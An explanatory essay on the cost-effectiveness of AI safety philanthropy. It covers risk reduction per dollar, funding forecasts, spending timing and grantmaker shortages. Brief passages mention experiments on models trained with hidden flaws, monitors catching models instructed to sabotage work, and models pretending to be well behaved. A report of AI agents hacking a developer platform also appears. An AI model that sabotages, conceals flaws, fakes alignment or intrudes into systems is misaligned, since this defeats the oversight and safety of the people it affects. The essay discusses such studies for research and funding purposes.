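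The second factor is very uncertain. Hilton's figures imply a cost of $170,000 a year per worker. In Christiano's estimate, 20,000 researcher-years of work (a thousand people for 20 years) reduce the risk by 500 basis points, which comes to 40 researcher-years, or $6.8 million, per basis point. With the calculator's 0.75% risk and 5% reduction per doubling, a basis point takes about 2,700 researcher-years, or $460 million, even before the discount for replaceability. The two costs differ by a factor of 68, although both measure work in researcher-years and use the same cost per year. Christiano's higher risk estimate accounts for a factor of 13, and his larger proportional reduction per researcher-year for the remaining factor of five.

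A count of researcher-years can still help a funder choose between similar programmes. If one training course produces twice as many alignment researchers per dollar as another, and the researchers are equally good, it removes twice as much risk per dollar, however much risk each researcher removes. The comparison fails when the programmes produce different things. A funder who knows how many interpretability researchers and how many policy advisers a million dollars would train still doesn't know which group would lower the risk more.

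### What experiments could test

Randomised trials like those used in medicine can't measure how much safety work lowers the risk to the world, because there is no second world to use as a control group. A trial across companies or countries would also be hard to run, because safety research spreads to those meant to go without it.

By the usual statistical standards, a trial of safety work would need about 13,500 independent worlds in each group to detect a fall in risk from 10% to 9%. To detect a fall of one basis point, which is what funders try to put a price on, it would need about 140 million in each group.

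Smaller experiments could test some of the steps between money and risk. A training programme with more good applicants than places could choose among the borderline ones by lottery, then check several years later how many of those admitted and those rejected work on AI safety. This would give some evidence on replaceability, which the student doubted anyone could measure, but it would miss cases where a graduate takes a job that somebody outside the trial would have filled.

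The safety methods themselves are easier to test. Researchers can train a model to have a hidden flaw and see how often a team that hasn't been told about the flaw finds it. They can also measure how often a monitoring system catches a model instructed to sabotage its work. Suppose better monitoring catches 99% of sabotage attempts instead of 90%, so only a tenth as many get through. If a quarter of the total risk comes from this kind of sabotage, and that part is proportional to the number of attempts that get through, the improvement removes 22.5% of the total risk.

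Both conditions are still matters of judgement. An AI capable of causing a catastrophe might behave quite differently from the model in the test, or a company might decide not to pay for the monitoring. When an experiment like these shows that a method fails, that is a good reason to lower one's estimate of the slope. A success is weaker evidence for raising it, because the method still has to work on more capable systems.

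Christiano thought much of the relevant evidence would arrive as AI improved. He wanted to see whether models pretend to be well behaved despite modest efforts to prevent it, how well simple forms of oversight work, and how institutions cope with similar problems. He also expected to learn from failure, since trying an obvious approach usually shows which part of the problem is hard.

### Could safety work raise the risk?

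How much safety work lowers the risk is uncertain, and some people think it could even raise the risk. In the comments on *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, Michael Dickens called the possibility of harm the biggest thing missing from the calculator. He believes much past safety research sped up AI development by making AI easier to turn into products. He also suspects, with less confidence, that work on today's models crowds out research that would matter more for superintelligent ones.

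Eliezer Yudkowsky went further in the same discussion. He thought it was very hard for work to have no effect, and that the whole difficulty was making the effect positive. In his view, even worthless research does harm because it takes attention away from better work, and researchers who exaggerate their results encourage false hope. Readers of Taylor's model had raised related concerns in 2022. They warned that a field of experts with an interest in sounding useful may make decision-makers feel safer than they are, and that fixing small failures may prevent the minor disasters that would have led to stronger precautions.

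A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a project removes 10 basis points of risk per billion dollars if it helps. Let q be the chance that it does harm instead, and let h be the size of the harm as a multiple of the benefit. The expected reduction is

10 × [(1 − q) − q × h]

| Chance of harm | Harm half as large as the benefit | Equally large | Three times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
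| 0% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 8.5 | 8 | 6 |
| 25% | 6.25 | 5 | 0 |
| 45% | 3.25 | 1 | −8 |

If safety work has a 10% chance of doing as much harm as the good it was meant to do, which is roughly what the student proposed after reading Dickens's comment, its expected value falls by only a fifth. A 45% chance cuts the value by nine-tenths and raises the cost of reducing risk by one basis point from $100 million to $1 billion, from the bottom of Zhang's range to the top. The expected effect is negative if the harm is more than nine times as large as the benefit at a 10% chance of harm, or more than three times as large at a 25% chance.

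Rethink Priorities built similar parameters into its twelve scenarios. The chance that a project has any effect is either 20% or 90%, and the chance that an effect is good is either 55% or 90%. Two scenarios differ only in the chance that an effect is good, and lowering it from 90% to 55% cuts the expected reduction in risk from 1.6 to 0.8 basis points per billion dollars. All twelve scenarios assume that harm is less likely than benefit and no larger, so the expected effect can't be negative. People like Dickens would dispute that assumption.

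Rethink Priorities' later software tool allows for projects that raise the risk. According to a commenter on the student's post, its default settings give a small AI project a 96.4% chance of having no effect, which is very far from Yudkowsky's view. If the project does have an effect, that effect has a 70% chance of being good, and a bad one raises the probability of extinction by 30%. If that 30% is a relative increase, a good effect would have to cut the probability by about 13% for the project to leave the risk unchanged on average.

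One reply is that safety research is too small a part of AI to speed it up by much. Some years ago, a supporter of more experimental work on alignment estimated that the world was putting about a hundred times as much effort into AI as a whole as into safety. If a dollar of safety research advances AI as much as an average dollar of AI research, doubling the safety work adds only 1% to the effort advancing AI. But the same person conceded that safety researchers may work on problems closer to the most advanced systems. If each dollar of their research advances AI ten times as much as the average dollar, doubling it adds 10%.

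Taylor replied to the worries about harm by arguing that, with so much at stake, the harms would have to be very bad to outweigh a real chance of preventing extinction. That argument works against ordinary harms, such as wasted money, but not against the claim that safety research makes extinction more likely. In that case, the value of avoiding extinction multiplies the harm as well as the benefit, so it can't change which is larger.

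Uncertainty about whether a project will help or do harm doesn't make its expected effect zero. If it has a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of doing equal harm, its expected effect is a fifth of what it would be if it were certain to help. The expected effect is zero only if the possible benefits and harms, weighted by their probabilities, balance exactly, which would be a strange coincidence.

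Safety projects can also differ in whether they lower or raise the risk. A technique that makes a chatbot more pleasant to use is much more likely to speed up AI than a study of how governments could verify a treaty. Dickens therefore advises people not to enter the field until they can explain why past safety work did harm and how they will avoid repeating it. He considers this more important than adjusting the inputs to a cost-effectiveness model.

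The advice matters most to donors who care about more than the expected effect. Some give extra weight to outcomes in which their own money makes things worse. Rethink Priorities finds that even a slight aversion to such outcomes makes every project with a 45% chance of harm worse than doing nothing. Projects that are 90% likely to do good if they have any effect remain worthwhile under small to moderate aversion. These donors may gain more from learning whether a project helps or harms than from a better estimate of how much it helps.

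## How does the assumed path of future funding change the estimate?

The effect of a grant made today depends on how much other people will give later. The relevant slope of the risk curve is the one at the total the world will have spent by the time advanced AI becomes dangerous. A donor who uses the slope at today's total, or at zero, will usually overestimate the grant's effect.

Future funding can change the value of work done this year. Suppose a donor pays for the best project that still needs money. If a richer donor would have paid for it next year, the richer donor now funds a lower-ranked project instead. The first donation therefore adds one finished project by the time the danger arrives, but that project is the lower-ranked one.

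In the running example, the risk is 20% with no safety work and 15% if the world spends $10 billion. On the curve where each doubling of the total removes about 4.2% of the remaining risk, the price of the next basis point, in billions of dollars, is

0.0001 × (x + 0.1) / (0.0623 × R(x))

where x is total spending, also in billions. The table keeps this curve and changes only the forecast of what everyone else will spend.

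| Total that others will spend | Expected-path risk | Price of the next basis point |
|---|---|---|
| $2.5 billion | 16.3% | $26 million |
| $10 billion | 15.0% | $108 million |
| $40 billion | 13.8% | $467 million |

From the first row to the last, spending by others rises 16-fold and the price rises 18-fold, but the risk falls by only about 2.6 percentage points. Somebody who learns that the field will be well funded should therefore worry slightly less about AI and expect a donation to achieve much less. With x set to zero, the formula gives a price of $0.8 million, which is less than a hundredth of the correct price if others will spend $10 billion.

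How much the funding forecast matters depends on how risk falls with spending. If risk falls in a straight line, removing a basis point of risk costs $20 million until spending reaches $40 billion and the risk is zero. If risk declines exponentially towards a floor of 14%, removing a basis point costs $15 million when others spend $2.5 billion, $56 million when they spend $10 billion, and $12 billion when they spend $40 billion, because hardly any removable risk is left.

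Nobody knows which forecast is right. If the three totals in the table are equally likely, the grant's average effect is one basis point per $59 million. A donor who used the average total of $17.5 billion would instead calculate $195 million per basis point. More than three-quarters of the grant's expected effect comes from the case where others spend only $2.5 billion, so the donor should consider especially carefully how likely that case is.

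### How much money is coming?

Philanthropic funding for AI safety has grown quickly. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the foundation committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Adding the published figures and plans of the other main funders brings the total to a little over $500 million for 2025 and about $1.8 billion for 2026. These totals count some money twice because funders also give through one another.

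Five years of funding would total about $2.5 billion at the 2025 rate, which matches the first row of the table, and about $9 billion at the 2026 rate, which is close to the second row. Reaching $40 billion would require a new source of money, which may now exist.

Anthropic recently went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). The same pledge was worth about $38 billion in March, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* A funding forecast based on the March value would therefore have been too low by a factor of about three by the autumn.

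UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* relays a TechCrunch estimate that covers other sources: about $80 billion in a company fund, $23 billion that employees have pledged and $53 billion that the company would add to match those pledges. That total can include at most a small part of the founders' $112 billion. How much of it materialises depends on the share price and on whether employees keep their pledges. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

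Only some of this money will go to AI safety. The company fund's first announced commitment is $200 million to study how AI affects workers, and many of the likely donors also care about global health or animal welfare. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, discussed the scale with Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. If AI fortunes add about $370 billion to philanthropy and donors spend a tenth of it each year, they will spend roughly $40 billion a year. If a fifth of that went to AI safety for five years, it would be enough to reach the last row of the table.

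The expected new funding might also never arrive. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked several people how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One said that Claude had estimated 10%, and that their own guess would have been higher. Chen suspects that existing donors such as Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, have also invested heavily in AI. If so, a crash could reduce both existing and new funding at the same time.

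A donation would do the most good in that situation, according to the calculation above. But another respondent suggested that funding might be worth much less after a crash, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly. Suppose the risk on the $2.5 billion path is half as high at every level of spending. The average price then rises from $59 million to $97 million per basis point, but that path still accounts for nearly two-thirds of the grant's expected effect. So this objection weakens the case for giving as insurance against a crash but doesn't eliminate it.

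New money also makes the alternatives to AI safety more expensive. The marginal cost of saving a child's life could rise from about $5,000 to $15,000 or more, according to Delo's *Tehnološka podjetja napovedujejo največji val vlaganj v dobrodelnost* (2026), a Slovenian newspaper report. If the cost of reducing risk by a basis point rose from $108 million to $467 million while the cost of saving a life tripled, AI safety would lose only about 30% of its advantage over malaria nets.

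### Early work and short deadlines

The timing of spending matters as well as the total, because early work can make later work more productive. Suppose an early grant makes everything the field does afterwards 1% more effective, perhaps by training people who go on to lead research groups. This is like adding $25 million to a field that will spend $2.5 billion, $100 million to one that will spend $10 billion, or $400 million to one that will spend $40 billion. On the curve in the table, the grant removes 0.98, 0.93 and 0.86 basis points respectively. Its value hardly depends on the forecast, whereas an ordinary project is worth 18 times as much in the poorest case as in the richest. A donor who expects funding to grow greatly should therefore favour groundwork, provided a 1% improvement is still achievable in a field that large. A training course that could transform a field of 300 people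 may make no noticeable difference to one of 30,000.

Transformer reports that Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pathogens, reasoned from the expected Anthropic money that if a lot of funding will reach the charities you care about next year, your own dollars are worth more now. This has to mean that they are worth more now than they will be next year. The expected funding usually makes today's dollar worth less than it would be if no such funding were coming, unless the dollar pays for groundwork. Coefficient Giving still gives a good reason to accept Kaufman's advice. It thinks money that organisations receive today is worth more than money that arrives in two years, because they need time to hire and make plans.

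Short deadlines strengthen the case for giving early, because money can't help if the danger arrives before anyone has spent it. Suppose others will spend $1 billion a year for ten years, and advanced AI is equally likely to become dangerous after two and a half years or after ten. If the risk curve is the same in both cases, the next basis point of risk reduction costs $41 million for a donor who gives now. A donor who waits until year five has an even chance of being too late, and pays $216 million. Waiting would be worthwhile only if the money grew by more than 39% a year. Most investors can't expect that return, although the value of the Anthropic founders' pledge tripled in eight months.

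### Displacing or attracting other money

A gift can also change what other people give. If a donor sends $10 million to a research group and a foundation responds by giving it $6 million less, the group gains only $4 million. If the foundation spends that $6 million on equally good safety work elsewhere, the field still gains $10 million. If it spends the money on malaria nets, the donor has in effect given $6 million to malaria nets, and the price of reducing AI risk by a basis point rises from $108 million to $270 million. If the donor's gift instead attracted another $5 million to the field, the price would fall to $72 million.

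Displacement is probably weakest where large funders can't give. In *Open Thread 451* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander writes that billionaires already cover most of the obvious opportunities in AI safety, but partisan organisations, and especially candidates, can't accept some kinds of institutional money and need small donors.

Political spending may also have sharply diminishing returns, or even do harm. *The Flood* (2026), an essay on the coming wave of donations, argues that too much money flowing through a few visible channels would provoke opponents and could make the subject politically toxic. High-profile spending by the AI industry has already led some candidates to avoid talking about AI. Few advocacy groups in Washington could take the new money, so wealthy donors might overload them or give nothing. If so, early grants that create more groups would be worth more than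 later grants to existing ones.

### Governments and companies after a warning

Governments and AI companies could outspend every philanthropist if something frightened them. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face over several days, and in September the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* (2026) cites the pollster David Shor's finding that, after the resignation, the importance voters attach to AI rose as much in one week as in the previous year. It also describes members of Congress crowding into a meeting to ask how much time was left. Even then, voters ranked AI only 22nd out of 39 issues.

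Attention to AI risk has been slow to produce public funding. Berger told Smith that government AI safety institutes have had a hard time keeping staff. A draft bill in the House of Representatives would strengthen and fund the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in exchange for overriding many state laws on AI. But if a serious warning led the United States to spend 1% of one year's GDP on safety, or about $310 billion, the next basis point of risk reduction would cost about $4 billion on the curve in the table. At that price, further AI safety work would save no more of the people alive today per dollar than malaria nets do at $5,000 a life.

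Companies' safety work also belongs in the forecast. A lab like the one in Gan's model, which spends $40 billion a year on computing and puts 5% of it into safety research, would spend $2 billion a year on that research, slightly more than all the philanthropic funders together expected to give in 2026. Gan also cites an AI Futures Project proposal to require labs to devote a minimum share of their computing power to transparent safety research. A donor who expects such a rule to pass should add the resulting work to the forecast, as long as it reduces the same risks.

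Preparation can still be useful. Berger sees philanthropy's role as building technical expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and he points out that regulators could later hire the people it has trained. This work becomes more valuable if a government response is likely, while a project that the government would soon fund anyway loses most of its value.

### How fast should funders spend?

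*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models the whole funding path. It assumes that one funder controls all the philanthropic money for AI risk and decides each year how much to spend on safety research, how much to spend on influence over AI developers, and how much to save.

Money the funder saves earns interest, while spending builds up stocks of research and influence. The amount of new research in a year is proportional to that year's research budget raised to the power 0.3, so doubling the budget produces only 23% more. For influence the power is 0.2, so doubling the budget produces 15% more. Research loses about 3% of its value each year as it becomes outdated. Influence fades much faster, with a half-life of 2.8 years. Competition eventually makes influence 50 times as expensive as in 2015.

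Research and influence combine into a single number, S, for how prepared the world is. If artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives in year t, the chance that it goes well is

Q(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−l × (S − S₀)))

This is the S-shaped curve from the discussion of log-odds, and the constants l and S₀ set how difficult the problem is. The funder then chooses the spending path that maximises

U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−0.02t) dt

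where p(t) is the probability density for AGI arriving at time t. The last factor is a 2% yearly discount, mostly for other disasters that would make the work useless. Cook and Corlouer solve the problem numerically with optimal control theory, a branch of mathematics for finding the best path of a quantity over time, and warn that the computer may miss the best solution.

In this model, the funder starts with $4 billion, which grows by 20% a year at first and later by 8.5% a year. The next table gives the approximate share of its capital the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The figure in brackets is how much higher U is than it would be if the funder always spent 4% a year.

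| Difficulty | Median AGI date 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (38% better) | 18% (18% better) | 15% (12% better) |
| Medium | 30% (39% better) | 12% (15% better) | 10% (12% better) |
| Hard | 35% (12% better) | 8% (6% better) | 5% (2% better) |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year, and concluded that they should spend more. The conclusion is much weaker when the inputs are uncertain. In a later simulation that varied nearly all of them, the best fixed rate was 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. The model has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook reports thinking about each guess for at least five minutes, but for only five minutes in some cases.

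Expecting AGI too late does more harm than expecting it too early. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) considers a funder that is nearly certain of the wrong timeline, then corrects it and adjusts its spending. The correction raises U by 40% if the funder had expected AGI too late, and by 20% if it had expected AGI too early.

In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, Michael Dickens finds that shorter timelines call for faster spending. He gives value to any money left over after AGI arrives, so the result doesn't depend on assuming that a funder who cares only about AI safety has no reason to keep money past that point.

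If a year's research output scales with spending to the power of 0.3, ten billion dollars in one year would produce only a fifth as much research as a billion dollars in each of ten years. If the coming wave raised the field's spending from $1.8 billion in one year to $8 billion in the next, an extra dollar in the first year would buy about 2.8 times as much research as an extra dollar in the second. This is the best quantitative support for Kaufman's advice, although it depends on a guess about how quickly returns diminish within a year.

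### The value of starting with more money

Cook and Corlouer also tested how U changes with the starting amount of money. The last column of the table below is calculated from their results by treating U as a probability of success.

| Starting money | U | Cost per extra basis point since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| $0.4 billion | 9.2% | |
| $2 billion | 21.9% | $1.3 million |
| $4 billion | 31.7% | $2.0 million |
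| $6 billion | 38.6% | $2.9 million |
| $40 billion | 66.8% | $12 million |

In this model, as in the three-path calculation, more money makes success more likely and the next dollar less useful, though the two models have little else in common. The model's prices are far too optimistic for most purposes. With almost no starting money, U is about 3%, so the model attributes nearly all of the chance of success to one funder's $4 billion.

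This happens partly because the model has no proper way to include research that others pay for, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness. They argue that the funder can ignore outsiders who do little, and that the funder's own schedule doesn't matter if outsiders do a lot. This is too simple for an S-shaped curve, on which outside research can make the funder's money more valuable. If outside research raised the chance of success from 10% to 50%, a small further increase in preparedness would add almost three times as much to the probability as it would have at 10%. Outside research makes the money much less valuable once success is nearly certain.

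The $4 billion soon proved optimistic too. Of the $32.3 billion that Cook and Corlouer credited to the effective altruism movement, $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the following month. If the money for AI safety halved as a result, U would fall from 31.7% to 21.9%. This loss is about twice the funder's gain from ideal timing in the middle case of their model. The smaller budget would also make the remaining donors' money more valuable.

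A clear warning shortly before AGI arrives, or "fire alarm", would increase U. If the funder gets six months' warning and can spend a tenth of its money in that time, U is 36% higher than without a warning. With a year's warning and a fifth of the money, U is 56% higher. The prospect of a warning also makes it best to spend more beforehand.

Cook and Corlouer's second model divides the field's resources into things that grow, such as skills and trust, and things that soon go out of date. In this model, effort should peak after the most likely date for AGI, because the field is still growing faster than the chance of a later arrival is falling. A commenter on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* wondered whether such a strange result was a reason to reject the model. It at least shows how much the best timing depends on the field continuing to grow.

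### The shortage of grantmakers

Money can arrive faster than people can find good uses for it. In a May 2026 post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, on top of the $1 billion or so his foundation would contribute in 2026. He argues that only a tiny number of advisers can find and check places for the money. Founders of new organisations are also scarce, but Muehlhauser thinks grantmakers can partly solve that by spending more time looking for them.

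In a comment, Scott Alexander doubted that money could go unspent while good groups lacked funding. The five groups he named were the research organisations Palisade and Apollo, along with METR, MATS and Tarbell, which publishes Transformer. He also recalled another grantmaker saying that the job needed about six years of relevant experience. He thought that if this was true, the foundation should say so clearly, because otherwise thousands of capable people would work hard on applications that had no chance.

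Muehlhauser didn't fully agree about the six years. Some generalists his team hired straight from university directed large sums within 18 months, but the team can take only as many beginners as its experienced managers can supervise. He declined to discuss the five groups individually and gave the general reasons described earlier. Another commenter pointed out that Coefficient Giving had already funded almost all of the groups, most within the past year.

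Both men could be right. Five gaps of $10 million come to $50 million, only 5% of what Coefficient Giving expected to grant in 2026, so filling them would do little to place tens of billions of dollars. But Alexander's list is more relevant to a small donor. Someone who trusts his judgement, or has their own good reasons to back METR, can send money this week without waiting for a grantmaker. For that donor, the shortage is a reason to give now, as long as a larger funder doesn't later give less in response.

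It is harder to judge whether more staff would find projects of the same quality. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team roughly tripled in a year, while its grants rose from $40 million to $140 million, and it reported that impact per dollar stayed about the same. This suggests the team had been missing good projects, though the team was assessing its own work. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gives some independent support in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025). He struggled to find worthy applicants in 2021, but by 2025 there were more good ones than the fund could support. So the list of good projects available to donors can grow as the field does.

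By September 2026, Coefficient Giving had found ways to grant more money with its existing staff. It shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It approved $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. It also approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. These changes suggest that some of the shortage came from the foundation's own procedures, as Alexander suspected, though staff time was still its main constraint.

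A new grantmaker's contribution is also easy to overstate. Suppose one directs $30 million in the first year, the low end of Muehlhauser's estimate. If all of that money would otherwise be spent a year later, and there's a 10% chance that AI becomes dangerous first, the grantmaker adds only $3 million in expectation to what the field spends before AI becomes dangerous, plus any benefit from the work starting sooner. At $108 million per basis point, that $3 million removes about 0.03 basis points of risk. If the backlog keeps growing and the money would never have been spent in time, the grantmaker adds the full $30 million, which removes about 0.28 basis points.

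### Donating or working

When staff are scarce, more money can make the next dollar less valuable and the next person more valuable, depending on how easily money can replace people. Suppose money quadruples while the workforce stays the same, and each doubling of completed work removes the same number of percentage points of risk. The table compares three ways of combining money and labour, each starting from one unit of both.

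| How money and labour combine | Work done afterwards | Value of the next dollar | Value of the next person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either can replace the other: (M + L)/2 | 2.5 times as much | 40% of before | 40% of before |
| Each partly replaces the other: √(M × L) | 2 times as much | 25% | 100% |
| Each is a poor replacement: 2/(1/M + 1/L) | 1.6 times as much | 10% | 160% |

In every row, the extra money makes the next dollar less valuable. In the middle row, the next person gets twice as much done because each worker has more money to work with, but each unit of work removes half as much risk, so the person's value doesn't change. The next person becomes more valuable only in the last row. A shortage of staff therefore doesn't guarantee that a career gains value when funding grows, because money also has to be a poor replacement for people.

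The choice between donating and working depends on the ratio between the two values. Suppose one more worker was originally worth $170,000 a year in donations, roughly what the field spent per worker according to Hilton's 2022 figures. After funding quadruples, that figure is still $170,000 in the first row, but $680,000 in the second and $2.7 million in the third. Somebody who would be as useful as the average worker and could donate $500,000 a year should prefer donating in the first case and working in the other two.

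The last row probably describes experienced grantmakers and founders best, since Coefficient Giving has had money left unspent because it had too few people to investigate grants. The row is a poor guide for junior researchers if mentors are the scarce resource, as Hilton suggested in 2022. For someone who could either work in the field or earn money to donate, comparing their own likely contribution with the donation they could make is a better guide than a general claim that the field needs people.

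These conditions could change again if AI systems become able to do much of the safety research themselves. Money could then buy labour directly, which would move the field towards the first row of the table. *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, Forethought, 2026) discusses why spending philanthropic money on AI labour could be valuable during an intelligence explosion, a period when AI rapidly improves AI. This is a reason to keep some money in reserve, though the reserve will be useful only if donors can spend it quickly. Someone choosing a career can't save their working years in the same way, so for them the prospect favours work that matters before AI can do it.
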